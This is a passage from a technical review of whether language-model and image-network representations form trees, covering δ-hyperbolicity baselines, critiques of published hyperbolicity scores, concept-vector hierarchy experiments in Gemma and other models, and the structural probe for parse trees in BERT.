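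### What random points score

If every coordinate of every vector is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two vectors in d dimensions averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is. In 2,048 dimensions the average is 64, so the standard deviation is only about 1.6% of the average.

Points that are all a distance of 64 from each other fit a tree exactly. The tree is a star, with each point at the end of its own branch of length 32. All three sums in the four-point condition are equal, so the condition holds. But the star has no hierarchy, because it has no groups within groups.

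Each of the three sums involves all four points once, so differences in vector length cancel and the remaining gap comes only from the dot products between the points. The two largest sums differ by about 0.85 on average, in any number of dimensions. Half of that, divided by the largest distance among 1,000 points, about 69, gives an average δ_rel of 0.006. Khrulkov and colleagues instead fix one point and take the maximum, which would be about 0.05 for the same points, or 0.1 on their doubled scale.

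Gilbert and Yim mention high-dimensional Gaussian points when discussing how a data set might "masquerade as almost hyperbolic". Murtagh observed the same effect with his triangle index, and Bradley reports Murtagh's finding that sparse random samples from a hypercube become increasingly ultrametric as the dimension rises. For Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions, the triangles are so nearly equilateral that about five in six would pass the 2-degree test.

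Fitting a tree and correlating its distances with those in the data can also mislead. Half of the variance in the distances between Gaussian points comes from differences in the vectors' lengths. A star-shaped tree with longer branches for longer vectors reproduces that half, so its distances correlate at about 0.71 with the real ones. A correlation of 0.7 between a fitted tree's distances and a network's could therefore come from pure noise.

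Real representations are more stretched in some directions than in others, so they behave like random points in fewer dimensions. The effective number is

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the main axes of the cloud of points. If a representation with 2,048 coordinates has a d_eff of 50, random points with the same variances have distances that vary by about 10%, and their average four-point score is about 4% of a typical distance. Each data set therefore needs its own baseline.

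A single extreme vector can also produce a good score. Suppose we add a fifth point to the square of man, woman, king and queen, 100 units from its centre and perpendicular to its plane. The square is still the worst quadruple, with a score of 0.83, but the largest distance is now about 100 instead of 2.83. δ_rel therefore falls from 0.293 to 0.008, although the four words haven't moved. Bradley saw a similar effect with Murtagh's index. In two standard data sets, measurements of irises and of wines, the index jumped when one distant point joined the main cluster, because a distant point forms a long, thin and almost ultrametric triangle with any two points close together. This is a danger with language models, many of which give the first token of a text a far longer vector than the rest.

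Dividing the gap between the two largest sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest removes both problems. The four animals then score 0 and the square scores 1. Gaussian points average 0.5 in any number of dimensions, because the middle sum is equally likely to be near either end. Adding a distant point no longer hides the square. The ratio is undefined for a perfect star, where all three sums are equal, which is reasonable because a star has no branching to measure.

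Whatever the score, a claim that training has produced a tree needs several comparisons:

- Random points with the same covariance as the real ones. These have the same stretched directions and the same d_eff, so they show what the overall shape of the cloud would score by itself.
- Shuffled data. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the points keeps that coordinate's values but breaks its relation to the others. Shuffling the labels is the right control when the test compares distances with a particular tree, such as WordNet. It does nothing for δ_rel, which doesn't use labels.
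- The same network with untrained, random weights, given the same inputs. Repeated tokens and the network's design can produce structure without any learning.
- More than one distance, such as Euclidean distance, cosine distance and Euclidean distance after whitening, since distances depend on the choice of coordinates. Squared distances belong here too, in case the tree is built from perpendicular branches.
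- The score without the few longest vectors.

### Image features and token vectors

Khrulkov and colleagues popularized δ_rel for neural networks. They took three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured Euclidean distances between the classifiers' features for four image data sets. They averaged the results over ten samples of 1,000 images. The scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 on their doubled scale. They described the degree of hyperbolicity as "quite high" because the scores were much closer to 0 than to 1, and concluded that visual tasks could benefit from hyperbolic representations.

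For comparison, they scored a random tree at 0, points from the two-dimensional Poincaré disk at 0.18 and points on an ordinary sphere at 0.97. Comparison with the sphere makes the image features look more tree-like than they are, because distances along the sphere's surface can score up to 1, whereas Euclidean distances can't score above 0.586. The image features therefore score between 29% and 44% of their maximum possible score.

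Inception v3, one of the three networks, has 2,048 features in its last layer before classification, and its scores were 0.21 to 0.25. Random Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.1 by the same procedure, so by this measure they are more tree-like than the photographs' features. A score of 0.2 is therefore no evidence for a hierarchy without a matched baseline. The image features could still have a hierarchy, because their effective dimension is certainly lower than 2,048, and real clusters of images would raise the score of an otherwise random cloud.

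Later papers use the measure in much the same way. *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) applies it after each block of an ordinary image classifier and cites the low values as a reason to build hyperbolic layers. *Geometry-aware Distance Measure for Diverse Hierarchical Structures in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2025) concludes from values near 0 that its image data sets "all have a clear hierarchical structure". It uses samples of 20,000 points instead of 1,000, so its values aren't directly comparable with those of Khrulkov and colleagues if it also takes the maximum. *Manify* (2025), a software library for non-Euclidean representations, includes the doubled version of the score and repeats some of the original measurements to check its code.

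Researchers have made similar claims about the vectors that language models store for their tokens. According to the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), methods that fine-tune an existing model in hyperbolic space rely on the observation that its token vectors are often already hierarchical. *HELM* (2025), which introduces a family of language models built entirely in hyperbolic space, justifies this design using Ricci curvature, a measure of how space bends around each point. It finds that the curvature among the token vectors of several ordinary language models is negative and varies widely in strength, and interprets this as a sign of hierarchy. Ricci curvature is local, so a negative value near each token doesn't establish that one large tree connects them all. The same controls apply to this measurement, starting with random vectors of matching covariance.

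### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

The largest set of measurements on language models is the *Hyperbolicity Atlas* of Yang and colleagues. They ran 2,748 prompts through ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from four data sets: mathematics problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) and questions likely to elicit false answers (TruthfulQA). For each prompt, they sampled 2,000 quadruples of token vectors at every layer and computed a score from them, which gave 818,904 scores in total.

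Yang and colleagues report that layer depth affects the score most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the median score was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers for all four data sets, then fell to between 0.549 and 0.676 in the final layer. Final-layer medians for the six larger models ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. They take this to mean that middle layers are far from tree-like and final layers are much more tree-like.

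These numbers can't be correct values of the quantity the paper defines, the undoubled δ_rel with Euclidean distances. That quantity has an upper bound in Euclidean space. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, M the middle sum, and D the largest distance of all.

- Ptolemy's inequality states that pq is at most the product of the two distances in the middle sum plus the product of the two in the smallest sum.
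- Two numbers that add up to at most M have a product of at most M²/4. Hence pq ≤ M²/2, and M ≥ √(2pq).
- The gap is p + q − M. If p and q both equal D, it is at most 2D − √2·D, or 0.586D. Shorter p or q can't give a larger gap, because the triangle inequality also keeps M at least as large as the longer of the two.

Half of 0.586 is 0.293, so no four points in Euclidean space of any dimension can have a δ_rel above 0.293, which the four corners of a square reach exactly. This limit applies to each quadruple separately, so it holds for both the maximum and the mean, however many quadruples one samples.

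| Points | δ_rel, as half the gap over the largest distance |
|---|---|
| Any tree | 0 |
| 1,000 Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions (maximum, one point fixed) | about 0.05 |
| Image features, Khrulkov and colleagues, halved to match | 0.085 to 0.13 |
| Square, the Euclidean ceiling | 0.293 |
| Ceiling for any distances that obey the triangle inequality | 0.5 |
| Final layers, Yang and colleagues | 0.405 to 0.694 |
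| Middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Yang and colleagues | 0.995 to 0.996 |

Every median and quartile in the paper's tables is above the ceiling of 0.293. A missing factor of 2 doesn't explain this, because it would raise the ceiling only to 0.586, which is well below 0.995 and below many of the final-layer values. Squared Euclidean distance and cosine distance don't explain it either, because both have a ceiling of 0.5. Yang and colleagues describe the middle layers as close to the upper end of the statistic, which suggests that the program computed something with an upper limit of 1. The paper doesn't link to the code, so the formula behind the numbers remains unclear.

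The error could even reverse the main finding. Many language models give the first token a very long vector in their middle layers. If these models do too, the true δ_rel in those layers would be close to 0, for the same reason that the distant fifth point hid the square. That one vector would make the middle layers look more tree-like than the final ones.

Some comparisons within the paper are still informative because Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to every model. The clearest is between Qwen2.5-7B-Base and a version trained further on code. The code version had a lower final-layer score on each of 50 programming prompts, with a median of 0.422 against 0.665. The difference remained when they measured the code that the models generated, and when they used cosine distance or rescaled all vectors to the same length. The two models therefore arrange a program's tokens differently,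 but the lower score indicates a more tree-like arrangement only if the unknown statistic rises and falls with the four-point gap.

The same applies to the paper's finding that model size has little effect. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters shifted the pooled final-layer median by only −0.029 for the general Qwen models and +0.035 for the mathematical ones, while medians for different models of 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.429 to 0.633. This comparison can't be made at the middle layers, because scores there barely differ between data sets. Yang and colleagues also ran a control with random weights on one architecture and two of the four data sets, and they take it as initial evidence that the measurements depend on what the models learned. The control can show that training changes the statistic, but a correct δ_rel is needed to show that training makes the distances more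 tree-like.

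## Do language models arrange word meanings as a taxonomy?

Yang and colleagues' scores describe the tokens of a prompt. Even a corrected δ_rel would not show whether a model places "dog" under "mammal", because any tree passes the four-point test. Testing for a particular taxonomy requires vectors for general concepts as well as words. Park and colleagues proposed a definition of such vectors, proved how they must be arranged if they exist, and looked for them in two language models. Critics replied that categories made of unrelated words produce much the same pictures.

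### What a concept vector should change

Park and colleagues define a concept vector by its effect on the model's output. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to λ(x), the final vector that the model computes from a text x, makes an animal word more likely to come next without affecting other choices. It must not change the probabilities for anything that can vary independently of "animal", such as the language of the text, or the relative probabilities of options within the category, such as mammal and bird. A vector that made animals more likely but also favoured mammals over birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

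The condition on choices within the category has a precise consequence. Adding a vector ℓ to λ(x) changes the log-odds of a token y₁ against a token y₀ (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by

ℓ·g(y₁) − ℓ·g(y₀)

where g(y) is the token's unembedding vector in suitably chosen coordinates. If ℓ represents "animal", y₁ is "dog" and y₀ is "cat", this change must be zero. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with ℓ. All the other words must share a dot product too, and a suitable choice of origin makes that one 0. In a model that met the definition exactly, "cat" would be just as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues don't expect training to achieve this. They expect the dot products to scatter around two values that are far enough apart to separate animals from everything else.

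An earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) treated concepts only as directions, since any positive multiple of ℓ has the same kind of effect. But subtracting one concept from another also requires their lengths, because the direction of "bird" minus "animal" depends on how long each vector is. The length comes from the dot product that all words in a category share. If u is the unit vector in the "animal" direction, and every animal word has a dot product of b with u, then the concept vector ℓ is b times u. Every animal word then projects exactly onto the tip of ℓ, so ℓ·g(y) equals ‖ℓ‖² for animals and 0 for everything else.

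### Why refinements are perpendicular to their parents

The refinement vector "bird" minus "animal" represents the choice between birds and other animals. Because this choice is within "animal", adding the "animal" vector must not affect it. The two vectors are therefore perpendicular in the coordinates that Park and colleagues use.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each concept vector is simply the average of its words. Every bird is an animal, so every bird word has a dot product of ‖animal‖² with the "animal" vector, and so does their average. Therefore

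animal·(bird − animal) = ‖animal‖² − ‖animal‖² = 0

By the same reasoning, "animal" is perpendicular to "bird" minus "mammal", and so is "animal" minus "plant". Successive refinements, such as "mammal" minus "animal" and "dog" minus "mammal", are also perpendicular to each other.

"Dog" is then the sum of the "animal" vector and two refinements, all at right angles. This resembles the perpendicular-branch construction that fits any tree into flat space, and squared distances add up along the chain from "animal" to "dog". But the theorem does not fix the angle between the refinements of two siblings, so the squared distance from "mammal" to "bird" need not equal the sum of their squared distances to "animal". Park and colleagues' result therefore describes nesting and right angles in Euclidean space, but doesn't imply that the distances form a tree metric.

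A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one of these concept vectors at each corner. If the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope must be a simplex, which is a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Three values could not lie on a single line, because moving along the line could not make one of them more likely without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

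All of these right angles depend on the coordinates, since a language model's output doesn't determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which independently variable concepts, such as sex and language, are perpendicular. They estimate them by whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

E[γ] is the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average but left out the rescaling, refinements were no longer perpendicular to their parents. The argument for whitening also relies on the formula that links λ(x) to the unembedding vectors at the output. Vectors in earlier layers have no corresponding unembedding vectors, and Park and colleagues say that their technique works only for the final layer.

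### The WordNet experiments

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and unembedding vectors of 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet entry, they collected all the words below it in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the entries with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

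To estimate a concept vector, the researchers used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the category's words have a large average projection and little spread. They then set the vector's length so that the words used for fitting have an average score of exactly 1, the score of a word that projects onto the vector's tip.

To test whether each category's vector fit more than the words used to find it, Park and colleagues fitted the vector to a random 70% of the category's words and scored the remaining 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words from the rest of the vocabulary scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the held-out words also scored close to 0. A typical WordNet category therefore has its own direction in Gemma, which extends to members not used to find it.

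They also compared the concept vectors with each other. Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors, including siblings such as "mammal" and "bird". After shuffling, a parent and its child share words, so their vectors were still similar, but siblings' vectors were nearly perpendicular.

To test the theorem, they computed the cosine between each refinement vector and its parent's vector. The cosines were close to 0, so the vectors were nearly at right angles. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines were far from 0.

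Finally, they scaled the difference between two concept vectors to length 1 and calculated how adding it to λ(x) changes the model's choices. The average changes in log-odds, with standard deviations over all pairs of words, were as follows.

| Vector added | Change in its own choice | Choice within one of the categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
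| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The change does not depend on the text because λ(x) cancels out, so the experiment needed no generated text.

The small changes in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random words has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41 along any vector of length 1. The changes within categories have about the same average and spread, so a direction unrelated to mammals and reptiles would have produced similarly small changes. The standard deviation of 1.22 also means that the odds for a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly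 shift by a factor of about three in either direction.

The large changes in the second column also need a control, because Park and colleagues fitted these vectors to all the words and measured the effect on the same words. If the words had random vectors and each concept vector were a plain average, two invented categories of 100 words each would shift their own log-odds by about 6.4, and two of 1,000 words each by about 2.0. The table has no row for shuffled vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.13 comes from meaning.

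### Invented categories

In a 2025 critique on the ICLR blog track, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on categories of emotions and on five "nonsense" categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. Both sets produced the same right angles and polytopes as the animal categories. The plots also looked the same when they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

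The emotion example is the weakest of the three objections. Golechha and colleagues object that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" are perpendicular when opposites should point in opposite directions. But joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, so they form a small hierarchy themselves, and Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't require opposites to have opposite vectors. The objections based on nonsense categories and random vectors are harder to answer, because these contain no meaning for a concept vector to represent.

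To explain the pattern, Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters, *a* to *f*, in a space of six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes the letters' vectors perpendicular to each other and gives each a length of 1. They then invent a taxonomy in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* is a "nant" and *c* is a "blip".

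Their post gives the "blegg" vector as *a* + *b* + *c*, which doesn't satisfy the relation between parent and refinement:

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

The length is wrong. A vector of length 1 in this direction is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/√3, and its dot product with each blegg is 1/√3. Park and colleagues' definition multiplies the two, which gives (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, the average of the three letters. With that vector,

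blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The corrected example supports the critics' argument because an arbitrary taxonomy of meaningless letters satisfies the theorem exactly. Whitening also subtracts the average, which puts the six vectors about 101.5 degrees apart, but the relation still holds. The refinement vectors of "lant" and "nant" are 120 degrees apart, like the leaves of the three-leaf star in flat space, so this taxonomy has right angles between levels but not between siblings.

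Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all its unembedding vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should hold for invented taxonomies to within an error of about 0.02. A result would have to beat that baseline to be evidence of what the model learned.

Polytopes are even easier to get. Three random points form a triangle unless they happen to lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a random point almost never falls inside a polytope with a few corners. It is also easy to make the words gather at the corners, because finding a vector that has the same dot product with each of 100 words means solving 100 equations with 2,048 unknowns. These equations almost always have a solution, whatever the words are.

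High dimension alone does not explain the pattern, however. If "bird" and its supposed parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, they will be nearly perpendicular, so "bird" minus the parent will point partly away from the parent, at a cosine of about −0.71. This is why the cosines moved so far from 0 when Park and colleagues used random parents. The cosine is 0 only when the child's component along the parent equals the parent's full vector.

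Nesting alone can make the difference between the child and parent vectors perpendicular to the parent vector, whatever the words mean. In an appendix, Park and colleagues give the example of a parent category containing *dog*, *sandwich*, *running*, *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*, and a child category containing the first three. If the word vectors are random and each concept vector is an average, the difference is perpendicular to the parent vector because the child's words are among the parent's. Their shuffled control confirms this, since the shuffled vectors were as close to perpendicular as the real ones when they fitted concept vectors to all the words.

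### Breaking the nesting

Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the words used to fit a child concept such as "bird" were no longer a subset of those used to fit its parent, "animal". The real unembedding vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones did not. Nava and Wyart (2026) obtained the same result for Gemma's real vectors in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, but artificial vectors built only from word co-occurrence also gave cosines near 0.

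The size of the shuffled effect is predictable. About 30% of the "bird" sample is missing from the "animal" sample, and with shuffled vectors those words have a dot product of about 0 with the "animal" vector. The dot product of the "bird" average with the "animal" vector is therefore only 70% of the required ‖animal‖². If concept vectors are plain averages, the cosine should be about −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, and about −0.10 when it has a tenth as many. Park and colleagues mention a cosine of −0.2 and call it "highly nontrivial" for so many dimensions, but the missing words explain a value of that size.

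With the real vectors, a bird missing from the "animal" sample still has roughly the right dot product with "animal", so the cosine stays near 0. But this was already clear from the held-out words, which scored close to 1. The perpendicularity that remains after the control therefore largely repeats the earlier finding that concept vectors extend to new members of the category, and it adds little independent support for a hierarchy.

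The control does rebut the claim that any category would work. Nonsense categories should fail it just as the shuffled ones do, because nothing connects a missing word to the rest of its category. Golechha and colleagues' plots don't bear on this, because they are modeled on figures for which Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to all the words. The critique does show that those figures, particularly the polytopes, are not evidence of learned structure.

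The similarity between siblings is better evidence for a taxonomy. No word names both a mammal and a bird, so nesting can't make the vectors for those two categories similar, and shuffling removed the similarity. The similarity could still reflect general relatedness rather than a tree. Park and colleagues didn't compare WordNet with a rival grouping, such as the way a pet shop groups animals. A model's vectors might fit both groupings about equally well, which would mean they encode several overlapping classifications rather than a single taxonomy.

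Park and colleagues mention hyperbolic geometry only briefly. They cite work that connects it with hierarchy and say they do not find such a connection in language models, but they report no test of it. Their experiments measure angles between concept vectors, and those angles alone can't show whether a hyperbolic description would fit better.

### Hierarchies inside the network

Nava and Wyart tested the shape of the hierarchy more directly. They drew many 15-word trees from WordNet, with two branches at every split, and computed each tree's Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between its word vectors. If dot products fall steadily as distance in the tree grows, the main axes of variation separate the broad branches first and the narrow ones later. In a small tree of organisms, for example, one axis splits plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from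 trees. Nava and Wyart measured how closely the main axes of the real vectors matched those of the ideal tree.

Their controls included shuffling the 15 vectors within each tree, which keeps the same words but puts them in the wrong places. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the tree better than the shuffled ones did, with or without whitening, so this evidence depends less on the choice of coordinates than the evidence from right angles does. Nava and Wyart then gave single words such as "Animal" to Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The middle-layer representations also matched the tree better than the controls did, but the match was much weaker than at the output.

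This comparison may miss some of the hierarchy in a middle layer, because the hierarchy may occupy only a small part of each representation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) searched for that part in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five kinds of hierarchy. They included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method can't handle.

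To complete a text such as "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from the child, "Osaka", to its parent, "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximated this computation with a linear map from the child's representation in one layer to the parent's in another. They made a separate map for each level of each hierarchy by averaging the derivatives of the model's own computation over many examples. They then ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent, such as "part of Japan", and classified a new child by choosing the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's representation. They built the maps from some branches and tested them on others, for example building them from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

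They also intervened on the model. Given the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they would subtract the vector for France from the representation of "Paris" at every layer, add the vector for Germany, and count the intervention as a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

| Hierarchy | Correct parent, range over four models | Successful interventions, range over four models |
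|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70–77% | 55–65% |
| Research topics | 53–69% | 12–19% |
| People | 85–92% | 25–69% |
| Organisations | 90–98% | 46–75% |
| Organisms | 75–90% | 12–65% |

These figures are somewhat favorable to the models, because Sakata and colleagues removed the cases that a model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz and reported settings for each model that scored well on both measures. The remaining errors suggest that the levels are partly independent. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but classed cetaceans as fish.

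The useful information lay in about 150 to 250 of the roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Maps built from one kind of hierarchy often identified parents in another fairly well, but interventions using those maps succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of hierarchies almost never. So the models don't appear to use a single direction for "is a kind of" or "is part of" that works in every hierarchy. In Qwen3 14B, the largest model, only 12% of the interventions on organisms succeeded, even though 80% of the parents could be read correctly.

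Accurate maps also don't establish that the vectors form a tree, because earlier work found similar linear maps for relations with no levels, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When Sakata and colleagues plotted the parents' vectors, places in Africa and places in Asia formed separate clusters, with differences in depth within each. They then used a method from topology to compare the shapes of the clouds of vectors. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, against 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. But the hierarchies' vectors had gone through the learned maps and an averaging step, while the ordinary nouns' vectors came straight from the model, so some of the gap may come from the processing. The study did not test whether refinements are perpendicular to their parents.

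Tests of the "is a kind of" relation also have to separate what the model encodes from what the probe learns about particular words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such tests on BERT, an older language model. In one, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to predict whether one word was a kind of another. Its accuracy was over 90% when the specific word had appeared in its training data, but under 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) reported that about twenty dimensions were enough to predict both a word's depth in WordNet and the path length between two words, though only for words in the same sentence.

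Cao and colleagues point out that some earlier probes were trained on both direct and indirect pairs. A probe trained on "dog–mammal", "mammal–animal" and "dog–animal" can classify dogs as animals without using anything encoded in the model, so they argue for training only on direct pairs. They tested six word relations in three types of language model. For one-way relations such as "is a kind of", the related words occupied a fairly distinct region of the space. But the models encoded the logical properties of these relations, such as the rule that a kind of mammal is also a kind of animal, only moderately well. One would expect stronger encoding if the models stored a clean taxonomy.

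All this assumes that a word's place in the hierarchy is fixed, which is true by construction for unembedding vectors but not for representations in earlier layers. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, one of which asked for the concept's category. Across 23 models, changing the prompt moved different words in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in movement. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a hierarchy stays the same when the prompt changes, so a tree found with one prompt may not describe the same words in another.

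## Do language models encode the parse trees of sentences?

Every sentence has a tree of dependencies between its words, which linguists call a *parse tree*. In "The dog with fleas barks", the verb "barks" is the root. "Dog" depends on "barks" as its subject, "the" and "with" depend on "dog", and "fleas" depends on "with". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

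| | The | dog | with | fleas | barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **with** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **fleas** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **barks** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

"Fleas" and "barks" are next to each other in the sentence but 3 links apart in the tree, while "dog" and "barks" are directly linked. The verb has to agree with "dog", not "fleas", so a model that tracks these links would more easily predict "barks" instead of "bark". Unembedding vectors can't hold this information because they are the same in every sentence.

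Grammarians disagree about some of the links. The table follows the Stanford scheme, which attaches "fleas" to "with". The Universal Dependencies scheme attaches "fleas" directly to "dog", so "fleas" is 2 links from "barks" instead of 3.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map that turns a model's word vectors into a copy of the parse tree. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words in a sentence, the map is a matrix B, and the probe's estimate of their tree distance is

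‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To train the probe, they adjusted B to minimise the error over all pairs of words in a collection of hand-parsed newspaper sentences:

Σ (1/n²) Σ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The outer sum runs over sentences and the inner sum over pairs of words. Here d is the tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence, including new ones. A second probe estimates each word's depth below the root as ‖Bhᵢ‖².

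They turned the estimated distances into a tree by computing the *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then measured the share of correct links, known as UUAS. A probe that linked each word in the example to the next would get three of the four links right and score 75%. They also computed a rank correlation between estimated and true distances, and counted how often the depth probe identified the root.

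They tested BERT and an older model, ELMo, against four baselines.

| Vectors | Links recovered | Distance correlation | Roots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo's word vectors through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
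| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

A linear map can recover about 80% of the links in a sentence's parse tree from ELMo's or BERT's representations, even though neither model was given parse trees during training. However, almost half of all links join neighbouring words, and an untrained layer with the same design as ELMo's scores close to 60%. Training therefore accounts for about 17 points of ELMo's 77%. The table has no matching baseline for BERT.

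*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article by Hewitt, illustrates the kinds of mistake the probe still makes. When extra plural nouns separated a subject from its verb, the probe still put the subject and verb close together in BERT-large, but it attached "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do.

### Why squared distances

In the example, "dog" is linked directly to "the", "with" and "barks", which are two links from each other. These four words form the three-leaf star, and no flat space can contain four points whose straight-line distances equal the star's link counts. Squared distances can match the link counts of any tree, using the perpendicular branches described earlier. Hewitt and Manning had found that squaring worked consistently better in practice, and *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* explained why.

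The paper also proves that no power below 2 works for every tree. Consider a star, in which every leaf is linked directly to the centre. If tree distance equals Euclidean distance raised to the power p, the leaves are 1 from the centre and 2^(1/p) from each other. The average squared distance between n points at distance 1 from a centre is at most 2n/(n − 1). With p = 1.5, the squared distance between leaves would have to be 2.52, but the average for five leaves is at most 2.5. A word with five direct links is therefore enough to rule out that power. Powers above 2 can also fit every tree, but the paper gives no simple description of the resulting arrangement.

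If each link in a parse tree gets its own perpendicular direction, 64 dimensions can exactly represent the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words. However, every sentence must use the same 64 directions, and B can only transform what the model's vectors already contain.

The fit in BERT is far from exact. In a perfect copy of the parse tree, every link would have a squared length of 1, but *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* found that the average for each grammatical relation ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 in layer 16 of BERT-large. The paper suggests that BERT encodes a quantity that ordinary grammar leaves out. The variation could also be error in the fit, since the two main scores depend mainly on the order of the distances and barely on their sizes.

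The same researchers looked for syntax in BERT's attention weights, which control how much one token draws on another when the model updates its vector. Given all the weights between two tokens, a linear classifier predicted with 85.8% accuracy whether they were linked in the parse tree, where guessing would give 50%. A second classifier identified the correct relation out of 30 for 71.9% of linked pairs. So the tree may be spread across the attention weights as well as the vectors.

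### Does the probe supply the tree?

A probe is trained on correct parse trees, so a flexible enough probe could learn grammar and apply it to vectors that encode only the identity of each word. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a flat probe trained on distance and depth together recovered 20.1% of the links from ELMo's context-free word vectors. Adding a small recurrent network to the probe, so that it could combine information from different words, raised this to 68.4%. The word vectors were the same, so the improvement came from the probe.

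The structural probe has less freedom because it applies the same linear map to every word separately. It can't use "with" to attach "fleas" to "dog" unless the vectors already reflect that link. It scores 26.8% on context-free vectors, well below what linking neighbours achieves, which is evidence that the restriction works. The untrained layer is a harder test because it mixes in context without having learned anything. Hewitt and Manning inspected the trees recovered from it and found that they were mostly simple variations on linking each word to the next.

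Limiting the rank of B, the number of dimensions it maps into, restricts the probe further. For BERT-large, a full matrix has about a million parameters, and one of rank 64 has about 66,000. Hewitt and Manning found no gain in accuracy beyond rank 64 or 128, so the high scores don't depend on the extra parameters of a full matrix.

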